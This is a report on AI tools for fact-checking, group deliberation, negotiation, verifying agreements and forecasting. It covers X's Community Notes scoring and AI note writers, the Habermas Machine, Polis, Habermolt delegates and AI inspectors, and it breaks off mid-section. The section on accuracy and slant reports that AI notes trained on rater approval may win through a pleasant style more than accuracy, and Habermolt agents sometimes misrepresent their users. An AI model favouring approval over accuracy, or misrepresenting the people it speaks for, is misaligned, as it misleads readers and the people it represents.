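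Cost is another obstacle. A tool that flags misleading rhetoric might make five calls to a model for each sentence, each using 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). For someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, the tool would use 3 million tokens an hour. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Correcting one social media post cost perhaps 1 to 10 cents. These costs add up, so it makes sense to check a text once and share the result with everyone who reads it.

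Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people are willing to say. If false statements reliably damage a speaker's reputation, fewer people will make them. Where lying is so common that nobody punishes it, honest people gain little from honesty. Forethought thinks an honest society would be harder for a would-be dictator to manipulate and more likely to notice a catastrophe coming. These effects are plausible, but only if many people see the scores or hear about them.

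### A shared record of arguments

When someone asks a chatbot to research a question, usually only they read the answer, and nobody else can build on the work. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, by Ben Goldhaber with Oliver Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation, proposes a "full epistemic stack" that would preserve this work. The stack has three layers. Ingestion collects sources and records who said what, when and in what context. Structure links each claim to the evidence for and against it, and shows where people who seem to disagree are answering different questions. Assessment is the judgement of how much to believe.

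Because assessment is separate from the other layers, two people who disagree about whether a health ministry is trustworthy can still use the same record of what it published and which conclusions depend on it, and each can apply their own judgement. But somebody has to decide what goes into the record, and a contributor who wants to mislead can leave out an inconvenient study. Goldhaber and Sourbut think the biggest challenge is probably getting people to use the system, and they know of many overambitious projects that failed.

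### How Community Notes scores a note

X's Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp approve its own notes and reject its opponents'.

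The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one with a formula:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be. The product fᵤ × fₙ is the effect of viewpoint, which is positive when the rater's leaning matches the note's and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all past ratings. It has no information about anyone's politics, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, point out that the viewpoint numbers closely follow the division between left (negative) and right (positive).

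Suppose that four left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and two right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. All six are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.4. The values that best fit their ratings of three notes are:

| Note | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | Total support | Note's leaning (fₙ) | Score (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.60 |
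| B | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 67% | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 67% | +0.25 | 0.35 |

Notes B and C have the same number of supporters, but C scores much higher because its supporters come from both sides. If X showed every note that scored at least 0.3, the public would see C but not B. Another hundred supporters on the left wouldn't raise B's score, because their viewpoint already explains their approval. But if one of the two right-leaning raters switched to supporting it, B's score would rise to 0.35.

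The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, so a note needs many ratings to score well. If the pull carries as much weight as five ratings, a note scores 0.33 instead of 0.60 when three raters on each side all like it, and 0.55 when 25 on each side do. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street, describes another rule that blocks notes with sharply one-sided early support, even if most raters like them. These notes stay in the category "needs more ratings", along with the many that hardly anyone has looked at.

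Agreement between opponents is a useful but imperfect sign of accuracy. A true note stays hidden if only one camp accepts it, and a false one can get through if both camps share the mistake. Still, notes have a good record on at least one contentious subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller and most of the co-authors work on Community Notes for the company that runs it.

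Notes also affect what people share. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The main weakness is that notes appear late. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites evidence that they have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note then cuts the remaining engagement by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the total. A note that appeared after 40% of the engagement would prevent about 28%. The public never sees a note on 91% of posts for which at least one was proposed.

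### Notes written by AI

In 2025 X began to let AI systems propose notes, which people still rated. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the bot that he says wrote the first one to win approval, and a lead engineer at X supported that claim. One of Young's funders was the Future of Life Foundation, which also ran the 2025 fellowship. When enough users had asked for a note on a post, the bot sent the post to Perplexity, an AI search service, and gave the results to Anthropic's model Claude, which drafted a note. Because models sometimes invent links, Claude then read the linked page to check that it supported the draft. Other filters removed notes on sarcastic posts and notes that mostly agreed with the post. Young called the bot mediocre, but its notes got over 700,000 views in three weeks.

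The largest AI writer is now the Community Writer, which Miller's team built. It uses two versions of Grok, the company's own model. In four weeks of June 2026, its widest feed contained about 683,000 posts that had raised some suspicion among users. A model that predicts which posts could end up with an approved note reduced these to about 117,000. The writer drafted notes on 77,000 of them and, after filtering, submitted notes on about 9,000. Raters approved notes on 946. The software also checks new ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, so that volunteers don't waste time on them.

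Anyone can build a competing AI writer, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, including a check for working links. Its daily limit then depends on its approvals minus its rejections, as a share of its notes. At 10% it can publish 50 notes a day, and at 20% it can publish 500. A developer therefore gains little by sending volunteers large numbers of poor notes.

R Street counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while the number of human notes stayed fairly steady. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52% of them. The number of notes reaching the public each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. AI is therefore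 adding many corrections that people hadn't written, but many others still depend on volunteers.

It is less clear how much better the AI notes are. R Street found that 18.0% of them reached the public in the seven months to March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But the AI writers worked from lists of posts that users had already questioned, while people can write about any post, including those that few raters will see.

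For a closer comparison, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The public saw 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result. Timing probably explains much of this gap, because when a post had both kinds, the human note usually came first and had more time to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties and the AI note won 54% of the rest, a small but real advantage.

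In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The drafts generally improved, most of all when a volunteer challenged the main claim. But collaborative notes reached the public less often than notes by people or AI alone, partly because too few volunteers rated them. They tended to cover posts that nobody else had written about.

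### Accuracy, sources and slant

These studies mainly measure approval. None had experts check a random sample of AI notes for accuracy, so a high approval rate may partly reflect a pleasant style. That risk is greater for the Community Writer, because its makers trained one model on what raters had found helpful and another to predict which notes raters would approve.

The reasons raters gave for their ratings of Li and Bakker's notes suggest that tone and sourcing matter a lot. When raters judged a note less than fully helpful, they called AI notes biased or argumentative less often than human ones (15% against 22%) and complained less often about missing or unreliable sources (22% against 27%). But they marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the model had treated a joke or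 an opinion as a factual claim.

AI writers cite traditional sources more often than human writers do. In the same study, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of human notes, while human notes cited posts on X over four times as often as AI notes did. The AI's sources scored 3.5 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, and the human writers' sources scored 3.2. But those scores came from a website that had rated only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human ones, and people who distrust large news organisations won't accept its ratings.

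Breaking down the ratings by viewpoint gives the best evidence on political slant. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters did much the same. For right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01. This gap could mean that the notes lean left, that right-leaning raters distrust the sources, or that the posts needing correction came more often from their own side, but the ratings alone can't show which.

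Forethought proposes a more direct test, the "flip test", in which a model judges two versions of a case that differ only in their politics, for example in the politician's party. If the verdict changes, the model is biased, and testers can show this without agreeing on a list of reliable sources. A checker could pass this test and still mostly check one party's mistakes, so testers also need to look at which claims it checks.

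Accuracy probably varies by subject too. Li and Bakker's AI had its largest advantages on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and it had no special tools for detecting fake images. Yet R Street found that AI writers flagged manipulated media in 39% of their notes, three times as often as people did.

### Lab leaks, black holes and eggs

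A note on X corrects one post, but many important disputes involve hundreds of connected claims. The Future of Life Foundation's Epistemic Case Study Competition sought ways to handle such disputes. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) announced about $200,000 in prizes, of $5,000 to $50,000 each, for AI methods that produce knowledge bases other people can check and extend. Entries were due on 19 July 2026.

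The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, even though two well-informed people debated it for 15 hours in 2024 with $100,000 at stake. Both expert judges decided that the virus had come from animals, but six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Double counting evidence is one way to get such extreme numbers. Ten clues that each favour a theory by ten to one together favour it by ten billion to one if they are independent, but by only ten to one if they all come from the same report. Tracing each clue to its source would reveal the double counting.

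By contrast, hardly anyone believes that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. The task there was to show what confidence in its safety rests on and where that confidence is weakest. The last case was whether eggs are healthy. Like most everyday questions, this one is vague, so a tool has to work out who is eating the eggs, how many, and what they would eat instead.

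The competition's *Judging Criteria* covered seven qualities. An entry should help a thoughtful person reason better about the case, work on other cases, and produce something others can build on. It should also improve with better models or more computing power, explain its method, and resist attempts to game it. Judges gave credit for new insights into the problem as well. To do well, an entry had to beat what a good general research tool would produce on the same question. Judges were also told to try each tool on a question they were curious about and to prefer a clear method with a rough prototype over a polished product that nobody could inspect.

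These standards are sensible, but none of them measures entries against known answers, so the results depend heavily on the judges' impressions. At least one prize has been awarded. Bruce Lewis (2026), in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, reported winning the minimum amount for HowTruthful. Its users rate a statement on a five-point scale and list the arguments for and against it. Each argument has its own page with its own rating and arguments, so readers can keep going until they find the point they disagree with.

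### What a checker can't settle

A search may find nothing only because nobody has published the evidence yet. When rumours spread in 2025 that Donald Trump had died, Young didn't want his bot to call them false just because it had found no reports of his death. He told it to write instead that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August, according to Reuters, and to link to the report. Readers could draw their own conclusion, and the note would still be true if the news changed. Young found it very difficult to make the model follow this instruction consistently.

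A draft note can mislead people even if it is never approved. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note proposed in October 2025 which wrongly stated that a television clip of a large protest in Boston that month was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post that is now deleted. Faster drafting gives people more chances to spread errors this way, however good the final approval process is.

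Other disputes are about values. A checker can find out how much money a wealth tax raised in another country, but it can't establish whether the tax is fair. It can still help by separating the two questions, since people who disagree about fairness may also have wrong beliefs about the revenue. But a tool built to find errors may mistakenly flag moral opinions as factual errors.

Another problem is that some readers don't want to know whether a claim is true. Forethought accepts that most people won't look for a claim checker, and suggests building the tools into social networks and browsers or giving them to experts whom others already rely on. Community Notes puts corrections directly under posts, so readers see them without any effort. Most of the internet has nothing similar, and people who dislike being corrected can read something else or choose a checker that always agrees with them.

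## Tools for group deliberation, negotiation and verifying agreements

Coordination tools are meant for people who may agree on the facts about a wealth tax or a new road but still want different things. Longtermists care most about using them for deals with very high stakes. For example, two AI companies might both prefer to slow down but keep going because either would lose customers and staff if it slowed down alone. AI can already help small groups write statements that most members accept. There is less evidence about AI agents that bargain for people, and AI inspectors that check secret sites are still a proposal.

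### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the best-studied tool for finding common ground and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement by reasoning together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Participants worked in groups of about five and never spoke to each other:

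1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts that the group will see.
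5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The machine writes new versions that respond to the criticisms, and the group votes again.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. If one statement beats each of the others head to head, it wins. For example, five people might rank three statements on the voting age like this:

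| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower it to 16 | Try 16 in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| 2 | Keep it at 18 | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 |
| 1 | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

The local trial gets the fewest first-choice votes, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins. The rule also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this predicted election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

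### How well it worked

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, 75 groups each had a member who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest win over people who had some training but weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's biggest practical advantage was speed, since it produced statements in seconds rather than minutes.

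The criticism stage helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two-thirds of cases. They might have liked whatever came last, so the researchers gave other groups some revisions that ignored the criticisms. Those groups ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the share of members on one side of an issue from the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. It didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, which suggests that mediation reduced division in a way that reading other people's opinions didn't. Human mediators may have the same effect, because opinions converged about as much in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement.

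Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so it can produce a well-written statement of a false belief that the group shares.

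The first statements weighted minority views in proportion to the minority's average share of a group, which was 29%. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%. People were still more likely to move towards the majority's position than towards the minority's, but the researchers found no sign that seeing more statements favouring the majority caused this.

Some philosophers object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation. On this reading, Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for good discussion rather than its goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it describes the discussion fairly. This answers part of the objection, but the participants never had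 to respond to one another, so they had no chance to build the trust that may be needed to carry out a decision.

### From five people to thousands

A human mediator can manage five opinions but not a thousand. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest mediating in layers. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and find a common statement at each table. It would then combine those statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten results into one. Residents could read all 111 statements and see where their own view had dropped out.

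Layers can also make it easier to lose a minority's view. If 200 of the 1,000 residents oppose a plan and two of them sit at each table, every table might reasonably leave their objection out of its statement, and the next layer would receive 100 statements without it. If the 200 sat together at 20 tables, 20 statements would include it. The town would need to pass dissenting views up separately, or let residents criticise the final statement as well as their own table's.

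Models that summarise everything at once have a similar problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The models consistently under-represented minority views. The study also had 4,500 other people judge summaries, and found that general-purpose models were poor substitutes for these human judges, so a city can't simply rely on a second chatbot to check whether the first one's summary is fair. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones never reached 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model trained for the task did only somewhat better, at about 0.48.

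These errors are hard to see from outside. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines a city that receives 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which are about the plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put those 200 under "community impact", and its readers would not know what worried the residents. Without AI, though, perhaps nobody would read the comments properly. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, something Weinberg thinks a city government could not have done before.

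Weinberg proposes that independent testers check whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and that public bodies refuse to use tools that fail. Participants should also be able to see how the software classified their comments and report mistakes. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, from Reboot Democracy, likewise calls for summaries that people can trace back to what participants said. These requirements are sensible, and the independent testing is a specific project that funders could support.

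AI can also support dissenters during a discussion, but the effect depends on how it does so. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in groups where some members had more power than others. When the AI offered its own counterarguments, discussions became more balanced and people were more satisfied. When it passed on messages for the minority members, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Higher participation alone therefore doesn't show that a tool has helped a minority.

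### Maps of opinion

Polis is an open-source program that maps participants' opinions rather than writing a single statement. People submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows which statements divide the groups and which ones every group supports. Community Notes looks for agreement across a divide in a similar way. Because Polis works from votes, it can find these patterns without analyzing the text, but it doesn't capture the reasons behind a vote.

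The largest recent example comes from Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County, which asked residents in 2025 what the area should be like in 2050. According to Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. The average participant voted on about 131 of roughly 4,000 ideas, or 3%, so the software had to infer patterns of opinion from very incomplete data. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

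PBS reported that about 10% of Bowling Green's residents took part, which is very high for a local consultation. But these people chose to take part, and the other 90% may want different things. A randomly chosen panel of 200 could be more representative, although far fewer residents would feel they had been asked.

A good map of opinion also changes nothing if officials ignore it. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action the real test of the Kentucky project. Warren County has at least kept using the results, which its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes as part of a wider effort to set priorities and recommend projects. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports that the exercise also inspired "We the People", a national project run by Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute. But Leighninger's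 *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026) says that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that have no effect, while more modest processes sometimes affect policy. Better software won't fix that unless someone with power has agreed to respond to the results.

### Choosing statements for a divided group

A group that can't agree on one statement may still want a short list that represents everyone. Choosing the most popular statements doesn't work well, because the largest camp can fill the whole list. For example, if eight people who are mainly shoppers and four shopkeepers discuss their high street, the shoppers' favourite statements could take every place.

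| Statement | Shoppers who support it | Shopkeepers who support it |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 8 | 0 |
| Plant trees along it | 8 | 0 |
| Let cafés put tables outside | 7 | 0 |
| Allow deliveries every morning | 0 | 4 |

If the group wants three statements, the three most popular all come from the shoppers. A proportional method instead lets each statement represent a third of the group, or four people. It could first choose closing the street and count four supporters of that statement as represented. Among the eight people left, planting trees and allowing deliveries have four supporters each, so it chooses both. The shoppers get two statements and the shopkeepers get one, in proportion to their numbers.

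Generative social choice adds a language model to this kind of method. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use the model to predict how much each person would like any given statement and to write new statements for groups of people with similar views. If no shopkeeper had thought of morning deliveries, for example, the model might generate that proposal from the shopkeepers' complaints. Fish and colleagues tried the method with 100 people and summarized the participants' opinions in five statements.

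On a list of five, each statement stands for 20 of the 100 people, so a minority of 12 is not guaranteed a statement. A longer list would protect smaller groups, but fewer officials would read it. The method's fairness also depends on how well the model predicts what people would like. If it predicts the shopkeepers' views wrongly, they can get a statement they dislike even when the calculation is perfectly proportional. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes a later system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Writing good new statements was much harder for the model than judging existing ones, so the system generates many and keeps the one with the most predicted support.

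### When the participants are AI

All these methods still require people to read, write or vote. Some designers want to give that work to AI delegates, so people can be represented in far more decisions than they have time for. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does this. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion, propose group statements and rank everyone's proposals. The website uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from these rankings, and recalculates the result whenever anything changes.

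Low and colleagues studied the site after it had hosted 140 discussions and found that the agents sounded too much alike. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves had an average similarity score of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on a new interview about the topic, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users didn't produce more distinctive opinions, so the opinions may have reflected the underlying model rather than the users.

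Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. Some of the others may have been happy with what their agents wrote, but most changed nothing even though the site emails users every week about an action that may have misrepresented them. Correcting an agent's notes affects only future discussions, so the most active users have the most old mistakes to find.

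The site also shows how agreement can make a statement less useful. Low and colleagues had two AI judges rate statements from 1, for a pure principle, to 5, for a finished policy. The site's winning statements scored 2.2 and 1.5. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the model had to take positions that some agents might reject. The judges disagreed sharply about how many would, which is another reason to ask the users themselves. One judge found that the specific statement suited agents better than a plain summary in 26% of clear cases, and the other put this at 87%.

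Other systems simulate participants instead of asking real people. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, presents a program in which several AI agents represent people affected by a policy, such as members of different demographic groups, and debate it. If the agents disagree, the program reports the disagreement and the reasons for each position instead of forcing a consensus. This could help an official notice an affected group that nobody had thought to consult. But a model generates the agents' opinions, so if it misrepresents single mothers, for example, no real single mother is there to object. Officials could use such a debate to decide whom to invite and what to ask, but it would be a mistake to count it as consultation.

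### Negotiation by AI agents

A negotiated deal, unlike a shared statement, commits each side to giving something up, and the best deal is often one that neither side has thought of. For example, two towns might be planning a joint recycling plant. Northby cares mostly about where it goes and Southby mostly about when it opens. Getting its way is worth 8 points to each town on the issue it cares about most and 2 points on the other. Each town gets 5 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 8 if Northby chooses the site and Southby chooses the date.

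Two people can find that trade in a short conversation, but six issues with five options each allow 15,625 possible deals, and ten issues allow almost 10 million. People usually settle one issue at a time, so they can easily miss good trades across issues. An AI agent could ask its town about its priorities, score every package and discuss the promising ones with the other town's agent. Forethought thinks these tools are most promising when time is short, many parties are involved or information is hard to share openly. It hopes the tools could help AI companies and countries find alternatives to racing that all of them prefer.

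Private information is the harder part. *LLMs as trusted mediators* gives the example of an AI company that admits it could accept a six-month pause. Its rival can then demand more. Both companies therefore hide their real positions and may never discover that they want the same thing.

A confidential AI mediator could take both sides' positions and reveal only whether a deal is possible. This protects the sides from each other but doesn't give them a reason to be honest with the mediator. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. If both tell the truth and the mediator splits the difference, the price is $80 and each is $20 better off. But if the seller claims to need $90, the price rises to $95. If the buyer also lies, claiming a limit of $70, the mediator finds no possible deal, and together they lose the $40 they could have gained.

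Better AI can't remove this problem completely. Economists have proved that, under fairly general conditions, no set of rules can secure every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations private, unless someone forces them to take part or subsidises the deal. A mediator can make lying less profitable, for example by checking claims against documents that the other side never sees. This could work for a company's costs, but not for how much a government fears losing an election.

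Another concern is that some people may have weaker agents than others. In the bicycle example, any price between $60 and $100 leaves both people better off, so a buyer with a weak agent could pay $95 and never learn that $70 was possible. Over hundreds of purchases, people with better agents would gain at other people's expense. Researchers can measure this by having two models bargain over the same bicycle with the same limits, then swapping their roles. If one model gets a better price as both buyer and seller, the difference comes from the model. Counting deals alone would miss the problem, because the exploited side also agrees.

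An agent also has to act on its own user's preferences. Habermolt's delegates sounded alike when they worked from notes, and a negotiating agent with the same fault might give up Northby's preferred site because most towns care more about money. For now, it is probably safest to let agents search for deals and have people approve the results, using a list of what each side gave up. This keeps most of the benefit of a fast search, but people would have to read the list more carefully than most Habermolt users appear to have checked their agents' opinions.

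### Checking a deal without seeing the secrets

Some deals fail even though everyone likes the terms, because nobody can tell whether the others will comply. Ordinary inspections can solve this, but a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory, and an AI company won't show its code to a competitor. Structured transparency means arranging access so that others learn the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. Forethought suggests using AI systems as arms inspectors, because people might be able to trust them not to leak what they see.

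For example, two AI companies could agree not to train a model above a certain size. They would choose an AI inspector together and write down the question it has to answer. The inspector would run on a sealed computer, read one company's records and ask for anything that seemed missing. It would then report whether the company had kept to the limit and whether the inspector had enough access to be sure. Afterward, the computer would delete the records.

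Language models can already read huge numbers of documents and find contradictions between them, and some chips can provide evidence of which program they are running. Nobody has yet combined these abilities into an AI inspector that rival governments would trust with military secrets. Those governments would need to know that the program has no hidden instructions, that the computer leaks nothing and that the records are complete. Completeness may be the hardest to establish, since a company could train a forbidden model in a building that doesn't appear in its records, so the inspector would also need outside evidence, such as electricity use or chip sales.

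Even short answers can reveal secrets. If a company has between 1 and 1,024 chips of a certain kind, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find the exact number, because each answer can halve the range. The parties therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as their wording.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 sites, ten of which are breaking the rules. If it catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the compliant sites, it will raise about 29 alarms, of which about 20 will be false. Someone has to investigate these alarms before one country accuses another of cheating. If a person does this, the secrets are no longer hidden from people, so the treaty also needs rules about who may look and when.

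These tools could be useful sooner inside a single country. An auditor or parliamentary committee that already has a legal right to see an agency's files could use AI to compare them with the agency's public statements. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people using evidence from faulty accounting software while insisting that the software was reliable. A system that compared such statements with internal fault reports might have exposed the problem much earlier. Researchers can test this on old scandals whose internal documents are now public, which is much easier than testing a tool for arms inspection. They should also test it on ordinary organisations to check that it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

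### Cooperation or collusion

Tools that help people cooperate also help them conspire. Companies that fix prices have trouble trusting each other, since each can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. An AI inspector that could prove nobody had cheated would solve that problem. People planning a coup face a similar difficulty, because anyone they approach might report them. A confidential service that introduced only people who had already agreed to join would make recruiting much safer.

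Forethought acknowledges that some coordination tools could help cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. It also worries about tools that make commitments impossible to break. A country could use one to make a threat believable and extort concessions, and rivals might then race to commit first. Humanity could also bind itself to a choice before it understood the consequences.

It isn't obvious whether coordination tools would help corporate executives or the public more. A few executives can already meet in person, but millions of customers can't, so easier coordination could help the public most. However, executives can also buy the best tools first, and their companies gain directly from using them. A public body may take years to approve a purchase that helps everyone a little. The effect on the concentration of power depends heavily on who gets access to the tools and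 when.

Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the contents of a deal secret but not its existence. Two AI companies that agree to slow down have good reasons to hide their code from each other, but fewer to hide the agreement from regulators. They may need a regulator's permission anyway, because competition law can treat an agreement to limit output as collusion. A mediation service could register every deal between large companies with a public authority and turn away companies that don't want their deals listed. Price-fixers would look for a service without that rule, so the rule would work only if the authorities also acted against such services.

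## From a forecast to a decision in governments and companies

Tools for forecasting, checking claims and reaching agreement change nothing until somebody acts on their results. Forecasters have tried the longest to get people in power to use their work, with little success. AI now roughly matches the best human forecasters on short-term questions, but inaccuracy seems rarely to have been the main reason officials ignored forecasts.

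### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a town council can hire a temporary flood barrier for $200,000, and a flood without it would cause $1 million of damage. Hiring the barrier makes sense if the chance of a flood is above 20%, since a 20% chance of losing $1 million costs $200,000 on average. The council puts the chance at 30%, so it plans to hire the barrier.

The council could ask a good forecaster first. Suppose the forecast will be either 50% or 10%, and the council thinks these are equally likely. It would hire the barrier at 50% and take the risk at 10%, at an average cost of $100,000. Its overall average cost would fall from $200,000 to $150,000, so the forecast is worth $50,000. But if the forecast will be either 32% or 28%, the council will hire the barrier anyway, and the forecast is worth nothing however accurate it is.

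Small gains in accuracy matter less for decisions than they do in forecasting contests. In the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a superforecaster who works at the charity Founders Pledge said they knew of no important institution that could usefully respond differently to 63% and 65%. Even a forecast of 10% is useless if it arrives after a council has signed the contract, or if it goes to an engineer who can't cancel the order.

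In this example, somebody already knew what to ask, but officials often don't, according to *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by the director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting projects for governments and companies. Senior officials may not know which risks to look at, while forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that nobody in government has asked. The director has also talked to people who build AI forecasting tools, some of them in government. They all said their users wanted help finding the important questions more than they wanted probabilities.

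One solution, which Taylor (2025) proposes in *Decision Modeling to Increase Forecast Usability*, is to map out the decision first, so that forecasters understand how their numbers will affect it. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* describes a related method from the Forecasting Research Institute called conditional trees. Experts name the events that would most change the probability of some larger outcome, and the researchers score each event by how much people would learn from it. For the council, a good question might be whether the dam upstream will release water on Tuesday, if a yes would raise the chance of a flood to 50% and a no would lower it to 10%.

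### A correct number that doesn't help

The British government's experience in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how a forecast can be accurate and still be no use. *Bloomberg terminals* quotes the forecaster Michael Story as saying that what Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, had found most useful was mainly explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts. The explanations helped people think about their options and the likely consequences.

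A forecaster might tell a prime minister who is deciding whether to close schools that there is a 90% chance of more than 10,000 reported cases a day by the end of the month. Even if this came true, the forecast wouldn't show whether closing schools would prevent half of all infections or none.

It could even have misled him. A forecaster who expects the government to close schools will predict fewer cases. If ministers find the low number reassuring and keep schools open, they remove the reason it was low.

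Two conditional forecasts, one with schools open and one with schools closed, would have been more useful. An explanation of how the virus spreads would have been even better, because officials could have used it to judge options that nobody had asked the forecaster about, such as ventilating classrooms. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says conditional forecasts of policies are often the most helpful kind, but that prediction markets have no good way to produce them. In November 2026, AI still did worse than superforecasters on conditional questions.

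### Getting it to the minister

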